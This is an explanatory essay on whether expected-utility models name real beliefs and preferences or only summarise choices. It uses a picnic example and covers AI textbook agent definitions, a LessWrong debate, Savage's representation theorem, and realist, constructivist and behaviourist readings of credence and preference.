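# Whether expected-utility models describe real agents or only label algorithms

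## What does it mean to ask whether an expected-utility model describes a real agent?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the result of an act is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes it as the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also under the heading *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to ends one already has.

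Decision theorists, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use the theory to define an agent as something that has probabilities and utilities and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Some think this definition describes real beliefs and preferences that guide choices. Others think it is a convenient label for patterns of behaviour, which applies equally well to a shopper and a chess program, and that we can learn nothing from it about the mind of either.

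### The model and its terms

Suppose someone is deciding whether to hold a picnic outdoors or indoors. She puts the chance of dry weather at 0.7. An outdoor picnic is worth 10 to her if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, while an indoor picnic is worth 6 either way.

| Act | Dry (0.7) | Wet (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic outdoors | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Picnic indoors | 6 | 6 | 6 |

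The last column comes from a formula. For an act $A$, take each possible state of the world $s$, multiply the probability of that state by the utility of what the act yields in it, and add up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(A,s)$$

This gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for outdoors and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6 for indoors, so under the theory she should hold the picnic outdoors. The 7 is a weighted average, not the value to her of any actual afternoon, and it matters only by comparison with the 6. The two options are equal when the chance of dry weather is 0.6, since 10 × 0.6 = 6, and below that chance indoors is better.

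The 0.7 is a credence, a degree of belief that theorists usually represent by a number between 0 and 1. The 10, the 6 and the 0 are utilities, numbers that a utility function assigns to outcomes to represent how strongly the agent prefers them. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and textbooks define it in terms of a weaker relation. In *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, an agent weakly prefers one outcome to another if the first is at least as desirable, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. The dispute is partly about whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in what someone chooses.

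The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the order of the outcomes. If an indoor picnic were worth 8, the planner would still rank a dry picnic outdoors first, the indoor one second and the wet one last, but staying indoors would now be the best act, by 8 to 7. The particular numbers are partly a matter of convention. If every utility in the original table is doubled and increased by 5, the expected utilities become 19 and 17, and the best act stays the same. Anyone who thinks that the 10 stands for something real in the planner's head therefore has to find it in the relations between her utilities, since the figure itself depends on a choice of scale.

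Expected-utility theory serves several purposes, which differ in what follows when someone breaks the rule. Suppose the planner goes indoors after all. If the theory is normative, an account of how people ought to choose, she has made a mistake, which does not count against the theory. If it is descriptive, an account of how people do choose (a use that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to classical economics), it has made a false prediction. If it is a definition of what an agent is, either she is not an agent or the credences or utilities assigned to her were wrong. Other values that fit her choice are easy to find. For example, a credence of 0.5 in dry weather lowers the expected utility of the outdoor picnic to 5 and makes her choice correct again. Representation theorems show how far such fitting can go. They prove that, for any preferences obeying certain axioms, there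 are credences and utilities on which those preferences maximise expected utility.

Some people would reject the repair. The planner may be certain of her 0.7 and still stay indoors because she dislikes the risk of a ruined afternoon more than the weighted average allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion as one of four challenges to the claim that the theory characterises all rational preferences, along with infinite or unbounded value, goods that share no common scale, and imprecise probabilities. All four concern whether a rational person must fit the model. Even if someone fits it perfectly, it remains open whether the model's credences and utilities are more than bookkeeping.

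### How AI textbooks turn the model into a definition

AI textbooks start from a definition of an agent that doesn't require beliefs or desires. According to a reader's notes titled *aima intelligent agents* (2024), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators, such as motors. This wording leaves open whether the thing perceives anything, and it makes agency depend partly on an observer.

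The same notes distinguish the agent function, a mathematical object that assigns an action to every possible history of what the agent has perceived, from the agent program, the software that produces those actions. A policy, as the term is used here, is close to an agent function, but it assigns an act to every history of both observations and past acts. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run. Many different algorithms can carry out the same policy.

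Two small programs illustrate the difference. Each reads the chance of dry weather and prints "outdoors" or "indoors". The calculating program stores the utilities of a dry outdoor picnic (10), a wet outdoor picnic (0) and an indoor picnic (6), works out the expected utility of each act and prints the better one. The threshold program stores only the number 0.6 and prints "outdoors" whenever the chance of dry weather is higher. They print the same word for every forecast, so they share a policy. An engineer could find where the calculating program stores the utility of an indoor picnic, but would find no such place in the threshold program. An observer who saw only the printed words would describe both programs as maximising expected utility with the same utility function. That description is true of the policy. Asking whether an expected-utility model describes a real agent is like asking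 whether the description is true of the threshold program in any further sense.

The textbooks use preferences to add rationality to the thin notion. In *9.2 One-Off Decisions*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, basic decision theory for intelligent agents assumes that agents know which actions they can carry out, that a probability distribution over outcomes can describe the effect of each action, and that utilities of outcomes express the agent's preferences. Together with an earlier result in the book about preferences, these assumptions imply that a rational agent acting for a single step should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The running example is a delivery robot. Poole and Mackworth (2023), who wrote the book, use Alice and the Cheshire Cat in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1* to illustrate why the theory needs preferences.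 Alice does not much care where she gets to, so the Cat tells her that it does not matter which way she goes.

Tompits (2024), in *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of lecture slides from the Vienna University of Technology, uses psychological terms to describe a "decision-theoretic agent" as one that makes rational decisions based on beliefs and desires. He contrasts it with a goal-based agent, which sorts states only into good and bad. If a goal-based agent's goal is a dry picnic outdoors, it rates a picnic indoors as no better than one in the rain. This distinction is useful in engineering. But the designers of a delivery robot typed in its utilities or wrote the procedure that computes them, so calling the result a desire adds no fact about the robot that wasn't already in the code.

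*Agent Theories* (1994), part of a survey by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, starts from the idea of an agent as an entity that "appears to be the subject of beliefs, desires, etc.", a phrase taken from Seel. It treats a theory of agents as a specification of the properties a system should have. An engineer can check a system against a specification without deciding whether the system really has beliefs or only appears to. Philosophers tend to ask for more than the appearance of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* takes decision theory to be as much about beliefs, desires and similar attitudes as about choice, and its central concern to be how those attitudes cohere. On that conception, an entity with no attitudes falls outside the subject, however well its outputs fit the expected-utility formula.

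### An exchange about algorithms and agents

Commenters on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued over this vocabulary in *Rationality Quotes February 2012* (2012), a thread for posting quotations. The discussion began with the joke that it is bad luck to be superstitious. It moved on to whether superstitions might be justified, then to gods, and then to whether some decision policy is so good that it deserves to be called objective morality. One commenter, referred to below as the sceptic, thought there might be such a policy. He doubted that a wise agent would keep narrow aims, and he was not convinced that anyone could build a general intelligence around an aim as crude as proving Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He suspected that such an agent would turn out to be incoherent.

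His opponent, who defended the ordinary model, claimed he could write down agents that follow timeless decision theory. This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as though it were settling the output of the computation it is running, wherever that computation occurs. These agents would care only about an abstract world. They would run on an ideal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and their utility would depend on how long they ran and on mathematical properties of what they printed, such as whether it was a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. He asked whether the sceptic's objection came before or after the step of writing down these agents.

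People in that circle found it natural to move from "algorithm" to "agent" without comment. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post that offered an alternative to Yudkowsky's then-unpublished theory, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code and to a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it decides by choosing a string to output. A reader who imagines being the algorithm is already treating it as something with a point of view.

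The sceptic did not grant this, because he did not believe that his opponent could write down agents at all. He said that people can only write down "specifications of syntax-manipulating algorithms", which are procedures that rearrange symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols may mean. He allowed that such procedures solve tic-tac-toe and other narrow problems, and that anyone who likes may call them agents, much as one may interpret the planet Saturn as an agent. But he considered humans and gods agents of a qualitatively different kind, and he worried about carrying conclusions from one domain into the other because both use the same word. He also accepted that people can use the mathematics of expected utility to label certain algorithms or to divide up the world roughly. In his view, this gives no assurance that beliefs and preferences exist "in any reliable metaphysical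 sense", or that the terms still apply outside the uses for which people made them.

The defender answered without using the word "agent". He considered a symbol-manipulating algorithm that looks, to a naive onlooker, as if it will keep to itself and prove Goldbach's conjecture. He held that whether the algorithm would output a proof on an ideal Turing machine is a question of fact, as is whether a real computer simulating the same computation would output one. He thought the two questions were equivalent unless somebody disputes very fundamental claims.

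We can predict what a simple proof-searching program will do without knowing whether it wants a proof. Such a program could go through all strings of symbols in order of length, check each against the rules of a formal system of mathematics, and print the first that proves a given conjecture. If the system contains a proof, the program will eventually print one. Otherwise, it will run forever. But this guarantee depends on unlimited time and memory. A physical computer would run out of both unless the shortest proof were very short, so a practical prover would have to search cleverly, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a clever search would find a proof even if one exists.

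The defender had seen where the difficulties would lie. Somebody who accepts the reasoning for easy cases, he suggested, might still try to cut it off at one of three places:

- **Complicated goals.** A proof of a theorem has an exact definition. "A pleasant afternoon for everyone at the picnic" does not, and a program that maximises some number in its place may bring about something else.
- **Hard reasoning.** The planner's 0.7 came free with the example. A system that has to work out the chance of rain from the physics of the atmosphere cannot follow every consequence of what it knows, and it has to use shortcuts that the formula does not mention.
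- **Embedding in the environment.** The formula places the chooser outside the table, looking at it. A real robot is a part of the world that it is modelling, and smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete description of it. Rain that spoils the sandwiches can also reach the circuits that store the 0.7.

Each of these is a claim about what systems do, and evidence can count for or against it. If the sceptic accepted that the algorithms systematically bring about their apparent goals, so that an observer can predict outcomes from those goals, the defender no longer knew what the two disagreed about. The sceptic had already admitted that he would need to know more formal epistemology and philosophy of mind to interpret some of the defender's questions with confidence.

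### Three questions in one dispute

The two commenters talked past each other because they were answering different questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

*Does the definition refer to real agents?* This depends on what the word "agent" refers to when a textbook defines it by probabilities, utilities and maximisation. The sceptic thought that it refers to algorithms and not to the agents people ordinarily have in mind. The defender's reply about Goldbach's conjecture does not answer this objection, since a program may print a proof whether or not it should be called an agent. But the sceptic also held that humans are real agents, while doubting that beliefs and preferences exist in any reliable sense. These views are consistent only if something other than having beliefs and preferences makes someone an agent, and he did not explain what.

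The defender has a stronger case on whether conclusions about algorithms transfer to other beings, because some conclusions concern only acts and their results. If seven days in ten are dry and the picnic has the values in the table, going outdoors every day averages 7 a day and staying indoors averages 6, whether a person, a program or a coin makes the choice. Other conclusions depend on how the choice is made. Suppose new heating raises the value of an indoor picnic from 6 to 8 while the forecast stays at 0.7. The calculating program switches to "indoors" once somebody updates its stored value. The threshold program, which stores only a single number, keeps printing "outdoors" because nothing in it represents what a picnic is worth. An observer who had labelled both programs as maximisers and expected both to respond to the change would be wrong about the threshold program. The sceptic's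 worry about using the terms beyond their purview is justified in this case, and it doesn't depend on the claim that beliefs are unreal.

*Do beliefs and preferences exist?* A commenter in the *Rationality Quotes February 2012* thread remarked that he could explain his own comment in two ways: he decided to write it, and the laws of physics produced it. He thought that both explanations were true and that confusing them was dangerous. If he is right, a complete account of the symbol-shuffling in a program, or of the chemistry in a brain, does not by itself show whether there are beliefs there. Another participant argued that an agent's decisions reveal only part of its values, because many different preferences can lead to the same decision in given circumstances, so looking at the decision alone misses information. That is persuasive if preferences are something more than the pattern of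 choice. Someone who thinks preferences are just that pattern will answer that all the missing information lies in the choices the agent would make in other circumstances.

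## Do an agent's choices fix the beliefs and utilities assigned to it?

Many credences and utilities fit a single choice, but the picnic planner's ranking of every act anyone could offer her contains far more information. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if such a ranking is orderly enough, and we represent her as maximising expected utility, only one probability for each event fits the ranking.

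Philosophers disagree about what that probability is. Realists about credences think it represents a state of mind that exists apart from her preferences and helps cause them. Constructivists think credences and utilities only represent the pattern in her preferences, so the ranking comes first and we derive the 0.7 from it.

### What Savage proved

Savage's model contains states, which settle everything the planner is uncertain about, and consequences, which settle everything she cares about. An act is any assignment of a consequence to each state. The word "any" matters, because she has to rank acts that nobody could carry out, including one that gives her a dry picnic outdoors on a wet day. The encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* describes the aim as finding conditions under which we can think of her as choosing *as if* she considered only her probability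 for each state and the utility of what she gets in it. The main conditions, or axioms, are these:

- She can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- If two acts have the same consequences on wet days, her preference between them depends only on what they yield on dry days. This is usually called the sure-thing principle.
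- Her ranking of consequences does not change with the weather. If she prefers cake to fruit, she also prefers getting cake if it is wet to getting fruit if it is wet.
- If she would rather win a small prize on dry weather than on wet weather, she would also rather win a large prize that way.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing what either act yields in any one of them, even to something dreadful, would not reverse her preference.

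Another axiom excludes people who are indifferent between all consequences, and a technical axiom is needed when there are infinitely many consequences. When there are finitely many, the same article states the theorem that a ranking of acts obeys the axioms if and only if some probability measure and some utility function give the same ranking by expected utility.

A lottery shows how to derive probabilities and utilities from the planner's ranking. Suppose it has 1,000 tickets and she does not mind which of them carries a prize. She can choose between a cake if the weather is dry and the same cake if the winning ticket is one of the first $k$. If she bets on the weather when $k$ is 699 and on the lottery when $k$ is 701, her probability of dry weather is 0.7 to within a thousandth, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow the range further. Her utilities can be found in a similar way,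 once a dry outdoor picnic is set at 10 and a wet one at 0. If she is indifferent between an indoor picnic and a lottery that gives her the dry picnic on 600 tickets and the wet one on the rest, the indoor picnic has a utility of 6.

Savage's proof needs infinitely many states because his last axiom requires that they can be divided into events as small as needed. Later theorists proved similar results for finite sets of states. But the Bolker–Jeffrey representation theorem, which models acts differently, usually does not yield a single probability function.

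Savage proved that an agent's preferences fix a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, but only among pairs that meet three restrictions. The credences must be probabilities, each consequence must have the same utility in every state, and credences and utilities must combine by the expected-utility formula. His proof does not rule out other credences and utilities that fit the same preferences without meeting these restrictions.

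### Credences that are not probabilities

Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), lifted the restriction on the formula. His example replaces every probability $p$ with $9p + 1$. The planner's credence in dry weather becomes 7.3, her credence in wet weather becomes 3.7, and her credence that it will be one or the other goes from 1 to 10. These are not probabilities, because they exceed 1 and the credences in dry and wet weather add up to 11 instead of 10.

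The ordinary formula no longer works with these numbers. It values the indoor picnic at 66 if she counts dry and wet days separately, and at 60 if she lumps them together. So the formula has to change as well. For each event $E$ on which an act's outcome is constant, multiply the new credence $c(E)$ by the utility and then subtract the utility:

$$V(A) = \sum_{E} \big(c(E)\,U(A,E) - U(A,E)\big)$$

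The outdoor picnic scores (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63. The indoor picnic has the same outcome in all weather, so its sum has a single term, 10 × 6 − 6 = 54. Splitting it into dry and wet days now makes no difference, since 37.8 + 16.2 is also 54. The two scores are nine times the original 7 and 6. Every other act's score is also multiplied by nine, so no choice the planner could make would distinguish the two descriptions.

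Many philosophers had hoped to argue from the theorem to probabilism, the thesis that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Their argument was that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has probabilistic credences. Zynda's example shows that the second step assumes the expected-utility formula. In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?* (2008), Alan Hájek challenged defenders of the argument to say which set of numbers corresponds to the agent's credences if both fit her preferences, and why the probabilities should be privileged.

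### Beliefs hidden in the utilities

We can keep the same formula if we let the utilities depend on the weather. Suppose the planner thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely, but every outcome has 1.4 times its original utility on a dry day and 0.6 times on a wet day.

| Act | Dry (0.5) | Wet (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic outdoors | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Picnic indoors | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6 |

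Decision theorists call utilities like these state-dependent. Each multiplier is the original credence divided by the new one, 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, so the product of credence and utility stays the same in every cell. This rescaling works for any new credences that give some probability to every state that had some before. We could put the chance of dry weather at 0.1 and still get 7 and 6.

The difference here seems to be more than notation. The original planner thinks dry weather is more than twice as likely as wet, while her state-dependent double thinks they are equally likely. Offering them the lottery would not reveal this difference. The double values a cake in the sun more than a cake in the rain, so she too would swap the weather for the lottery at about 700 tickets.

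Watching the two planners learn would not tell them apart either. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain before 70 per cent of wet days and 30 per cent of dry days, and he has just predicted rain. If both planners update by Bayes' rule, the original planner's credence in dry weather falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and her expected utilities become 5 outdoors and 6 indoors. Her double's credence falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and her expected utilities become 4.2 and 5.04. Both move the picnic indoors. The double's expected utilities are each 0.84 times the original's, so the two would still agree about every other act.

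Savage's defenders can reply that describing the consequences fully would remove the problem. If an indoor picnic with rain on the roof is a different consequence from an indoor picnic in sunshine, each can have its own fixed utility. But the theorem requires the planner to rank every assignment of consequences to states, including one that gives her rain on the roof on a dry day. Including more detail about the weather in the consequences creates more of these impossible assignments, so more of her ranking covers choices she could never face.

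### Which rewritings change the psychology?

Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks when two such descriptions say the same thing in different ways. He compares six packages of credences, utilities and a rule for combining them, all of which determine the same preferences. The table applies each package to the picnic, and its last column lists the views he discusses that treat the package as equivalent to ordinary expected utility.

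| Package | Dry | Wet | Outdoors | Indoors | Equivalent according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, $p$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 6 | (the standard) |
| Scaled, $10p$ | 7 | 3 | 70 | 60 | scalar realism, structural realism, constructivism |
| Affine, $9p + 1$ | 7.3 | 3.7 | 63 | 54 | structural realism, constructivism |
| Multiplicative, $10^p$ | 5.01 | 2.00 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | structural realism, constructivism |
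| Rank-dependent | 0.49 | 0.09 | 7 | 6 | constructivism |
| State-dependent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 6 | constructivism |

In the multiplicative package, the value of an act is the product of the credences, each raised to the power of its corresponding utility. The rank-dependent package adds a risk function, which represents an attitude to risk separate from belief and desire. Here the credences are the squares of the original probabilities and the risk function takes square roots, so a credence of 0.49 counts as 0.7 when she chooses.

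Numerical realism is missing from the last column because it accepts no equivalents. It holds that at most one assignment of numbers correctly represents someone's credences. Elliott thinks that beginners often assume this, and he finds the same assumption in Hájek's answer to the obvious objection that the supposed rivals are the same credences in different units. Hájek's admittedly "flat-footed" answer was that probability has a standard definition, which a non-additive measure like $9p + 1$ does not meet. Elliott agrees about the definition but denies that it helps. Only a function from events to numbers can obey or break the laws of probability. A credence is a psychological state, and even if a probability function represents it accurately, other functions might too. Probabilism can therefore keep its usual definition even if $p$ and $9p + 1$ represent the same credences. This seems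 right, since measuring a table in inches and in centimetres gives different numbers for the same length.

Scalar realism allows a change of unit. Multiplying every credence by 10, like rescaling the utilities, leaves the preferences unchanged under the same rule. Replacing 0.7 by 7.3 does not preserve the preferences if the rule stays fixed, so a scalar realist concludes that the affine package describes a different mind.

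Elliott's own view, structural realism, is that the rule should change with the form of representation. We normally represent lengths so that planks of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end add up to 5. We could instead represent each length by 10 raised to the power of its length in metres, and then we would multiply, so the two planks would give $10^2 \times 10^3 = 10^5$. We would also have to rewrite physical laws such as Hooke's law, on which the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the extension. The old equation would be false with the new numbers, although springs would behave exactly as before.

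To make "same structure" precise, Elliott first requires that credences and utilities remain independent, so that any permitted credences can go with any permitted utilities. He then requires one fixed, reversible rule for translating the credences and another for the utilities, such that the translated pair always yields the same preferences as the original pair. The affine package passes this test because multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1, while leaving utilities unchanged, preserves an agent's preferences whatever she believes or wants.

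The state-dependent package fails because no fixed rule can translate the indoor picnic's utility of 6 into both 8.4 on dry days and 3.6 on wet days. The credences fail too, since 0.7 and 0.3 both become 0.5 and cannot be translated back. The multiplier of 1.4 also depends partly on belief, because it is the ratio of two credences. If the original planner became more confident of sunshine while we held her double's credence at 0.5, we would have to change the double's utilities to match, even though nobody's desires had changed. State-dependent theory as a whole also permits preferences that Savage's axioms forbid, such as preferring cake to fruit in the sun and fruit to cake in the rain. Expected utility theory is the special case in which utilities do not vary with the state, and the double falls outside it.

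The rank-dependent package is less clear-cut. On the usual reading, the planner has a real attitude to risk that plays no part in expected utility theory, so her psychology is different. Elliott also considers a reading on which the credence and the risk function together make up what expected utility theory treats as a single credence. On that reading, the package is a more detailed account of how she comes to have a credence of 0.7, and the 0.49 is only one component of that credence.

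This classification depends on a judgement about what counts as a sensible translation. Elliott concedes that artificial ways of matching the parts of two theories might produce further equivalences, but he dismisses them as formal curiosities. A constructivist may suspect that this judgement already assumes realism. Even so, the difference between $9p + 1$ and the double's 0.5 is not arbitrary, because someone can apply the first rewriting without knowing anything about the planner, whereas the second has to be tailored to her.

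Structural realism therefore answers Zynda's example, since the affine package is no rival to the probabilities if it is only notation. But if the state-dependent package describes a different psychology, two kinds of mind have exactly the same preferences, and a realist cannot tell from the preferences alone which kind the planner has. A constructivist avoids this problem because she thinks there is no further fact to find. She can adopt the convention that utilities are the same in every state and report 0.7, but she then has to accept that "the planner thinks dry weather more likely than wet" is true only relative to that convention.

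### From a possible representation to an actual belief

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems cannot establish what credences and utilities are, or that we ought to maximise expected utility. They start from the point that a thing can be represented as something it is not. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires of work.

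Meacham and Weisberg add a case in which an agent's preferences no longer match his beliefs and desires. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that one course of action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem still applies to his preferences, and it assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. Meacham and Weisberg allow that such a mind may be impossible, but they say that this is an extra assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem does not supply.

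Meacham and Weisberg then ask what kind of assumption it could be. If it is empirical, the boldest version says that real people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the fitted numbers are their real credences and utilities. Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence against this. Many people, for example, will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A weaker version says that expected utility is a good approximation, but they reply that rival theories at the same level of abstraction approximate people better. The most cautious version says only that *if* our preferences satisfied the axioms, the fitted numbers would be our credences and utilities. No experiment contradicts or supports this, since nobody has met people whose preferences do satisfy them. Such people might have state-dependent utilities, as we arguably do already.

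Constructivists instead make the link true by definition, so that "credence" just means the number the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves the theory unable to give advice. If having credences and utilities means having preferences that fit the formula, then everyone who has them already maximises expected utility, and it is pointless to tell anyone to do so. The definition also has the odd implication that people whose preferences violate the axioms have no credences, even if they are fairly sure it will rain.

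A constructivist could answer that the advice is in the axioms, and that the numbers merely summarise what someone who follows them would do. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem then justifies nothing, because the argument already assumes that preferences should be orderly and so gives anyone who doubts the axioms no new reason to accept them. This is a serious loss for a philosopher who wanted to prove that we should maximise expected utility, but it matters much less to an economist who wanted a compact record of choices.

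The same gap undermines the argument about how we ought to choose. Suppose drinking an aged whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given his actual beliefs and desires, but he pours it down the sink. He still satisfies the axioms as long as his preferences match those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility.

David Christensen tried to connect belief to preference with a further norm instead of a claim about psychology. He proposed that anyone who is more confident of one event than another ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on the more likely one. This would forbid some mismatches between belief and preference, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that it constrains only the order of the credences. Their counterexample replaces each probability $p$ below 1 with $1/(1-p) - 2$. For the picnic, this gives about 1.33 for dry weather and −0.57 for wet. These numbers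 break the laws of probability, but the planner still stakes her prize on dry weather, as the norm requires.

Zynda proposed that only the features shared by all the fitting credence functions are real. He took these to be facts about order, so the planner can think dry weather more likely than wet, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need facts about how much more likely people think one thing is than another to explain ordinary behaviour. People would immediately choose to bet on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would hesitate between betting on Bush being an alien and betting on Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence presumably explains some of the difference in hesitation.

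Elliott rejects the principle behind the proposal, that a feature is meaningful only if all the fitting functions share it. Addition is meaningful on the metre scale even though lengths do not add on the multiplicative scale. The proposal faces a further difficulty if "fitting" includes state-dependent utilities. The planner's double treats dry and wet weather as equally likely, so the fitting functions would not even share the order of the probabilities.

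The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that Savage's numbers need not be an agent's actual beliefs and desires, but suggests that inference to the best explanation favours taking them that way. This is the most promising reply on behalf of the theorem, though it is not a proof. The picnic example gives it some support, because a credence of 0.7 with steady utilities explains the planner's ranking more simply than a credence of 0.5 with utilities that happen to be scaled by exactly 1.4 and 0.6. The argument is weaker for people whose preferences break the axioms, since expected utility may not be the best explanation of what they do.

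Beliefs affect emotion and memory as well as choice, so an explanation can also draw on evidence that the theorem leaves out. If the planner's credence in dry weather is 0.7, rain should surprise her more than sunshine would, whereas her double should find them equally surprising. A realist who can measure surprise can therefore tell the two women apart, even though they would always make the same choices. A constructivist can accept the measurement and deny that it has anything to do with credence.

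## Are preferences in decision theory states of mind or summaries of choice?

Savage's theorem starts from the planner's preferences but does not settle what a preference is. "She prefers the outdoor picnic" might describe a state of mind that leads her outdoors, or it might mean only that she goes outdoors when she could stay in. Mentalists think the terms of decision theory name real mental states, while behaviourists think they only redescribe choice behaviour. Behavioural economists are not behaviourists, despite the similar name. Moscati (2021) points out in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that they want to put more psychology into economics, whereas behaviourists want to keep it out.

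### Revealed preference

Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks replaced it with an index of preferences, which records only how someone ranks things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to do without preferences too, and to derive the standard theory of consumer demand from choices alone. He assumed only that a person who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. If the planner buys cakes when she could have afforded sandwiches, she should not buy the sandwiches when she could have afforded the cakes. An economist can check this from her receipts without asking what she enjoys. This approach became known as revealed preference theory. Historians disagree about whether Samuelson himself was a behaviourist.

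The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- Only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory.
- Two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

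If preferences are summaries of choice, the descriptions of the planner and her state-dependent double from the previous section are the same theory written in two ways, even if rain surprises one of them more than the other.

A modern economist can treat preferences as summaries of choice without denying that minds are real. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the view's main attraction is that it lets economists treat the causes of choice as a black box. People choose from habit, impulse, a sense of duty or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about the details. Researchers have also fitted decision theory to the choices of rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If all these choosers are consistent, an economist can use the same mathematics for each of them without deciding how any of them thinks.

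The best-known objection to behaviourism concerns beliefs. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, rejects both mentalism and behaviourism, and illustrates the objection with two men who go to the same restaurant, Pizza Bella Napoli. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, while Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and believes both are open. They make the same choice despite having different preferences. A behaviourist could add the men's beliefs to the description of the situation, but this would introduce the kind of psychological concept she wanted to avoid. She could instead try to infer their beliefs from their behaviour, but Guala concludes that this is circular, because she would first need to know their preferences.

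Savage's theorem partly avoids this problem because it derives probabilities and utilities together. If Tony would rather stake a prize on Vesuvio being closed than on its being open, we can infer that he thinks it is more likely to be closed, without assuming anything about his desire for pizza. But the method works only if the economist describes the acts as Tony understands them. Thoma accepts this requirement but considers it a small concession, since it brings in beliefs but no desires.

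Another objection is that economists need preferences between things nobody can choose. In a game, a player has preferences among outcomes she can't choose alone, because they also depend on what the other players do. Moscati reports that Ran Spiegler, Andrew Caplin and others found such preferences in many models of individual choice, including one by Gul and Pesendorfer themselves. Behaviourists usually answer that a preference covers what someone *would* choose if she had the chance. That answer works, but it gives up part of the original programme, because nobody can observe a choice that was never available.

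The behaviourist reading is often enough for prediction. A baker can decide how many cakes to make by recording what customers bought at each price and projecting the pattern. This method becomes risky when conditions change in ways the record does not cover. Nobody could have predicted from the threshold program's past outputs alone that it would not account for the new heating. Moscati makes a similar complaint about black boxes. He agrees with Thoma about the benefits of leaving the box closed but thinks she neglects the drawbacks, though she accepts that opening it may be worthwhile when people systematically violate the theory.

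### Electrons and preferences

Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. Physicists see only a trail of condensed vapour in a cloud chamber, and they believe in electrons because their best theory of such trails includes them. In this comparison, choices correspond to the trail and preferences to the electrons.

The evidence for a theory is distinct from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only evidence about choices and still hold a theory about minds. Dietrich and List therefore split revealed preference theory into two theses. The epistemological thesis restricts the evidence to choices. They consider this restriction coherent but arbitrary, because sciences often gain new kinds of evidence. The ontological thesis is that choices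 and patterns of choice are the only real things in an economic theory. Only the ontological thesis conflicts with mentalism.

Their positive argument has three premises. First, our best theories of economic choice contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs. Second, in any normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theory needs in order to be true is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Third, economics is a normal science. It follows that we should provisionally accept that something real corresponds to the preferences and beliefs in these theories.

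A critic could accept that preferences correspond to something real but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List answer with a weak form of functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays. In their view, beliefs represent the world for an agent and preferences motivate her actions, so a state that plays either role is at least likely to be mental. They also accept that decision theory simplifies the states it describes, as a physical theory simplifies a volcano.

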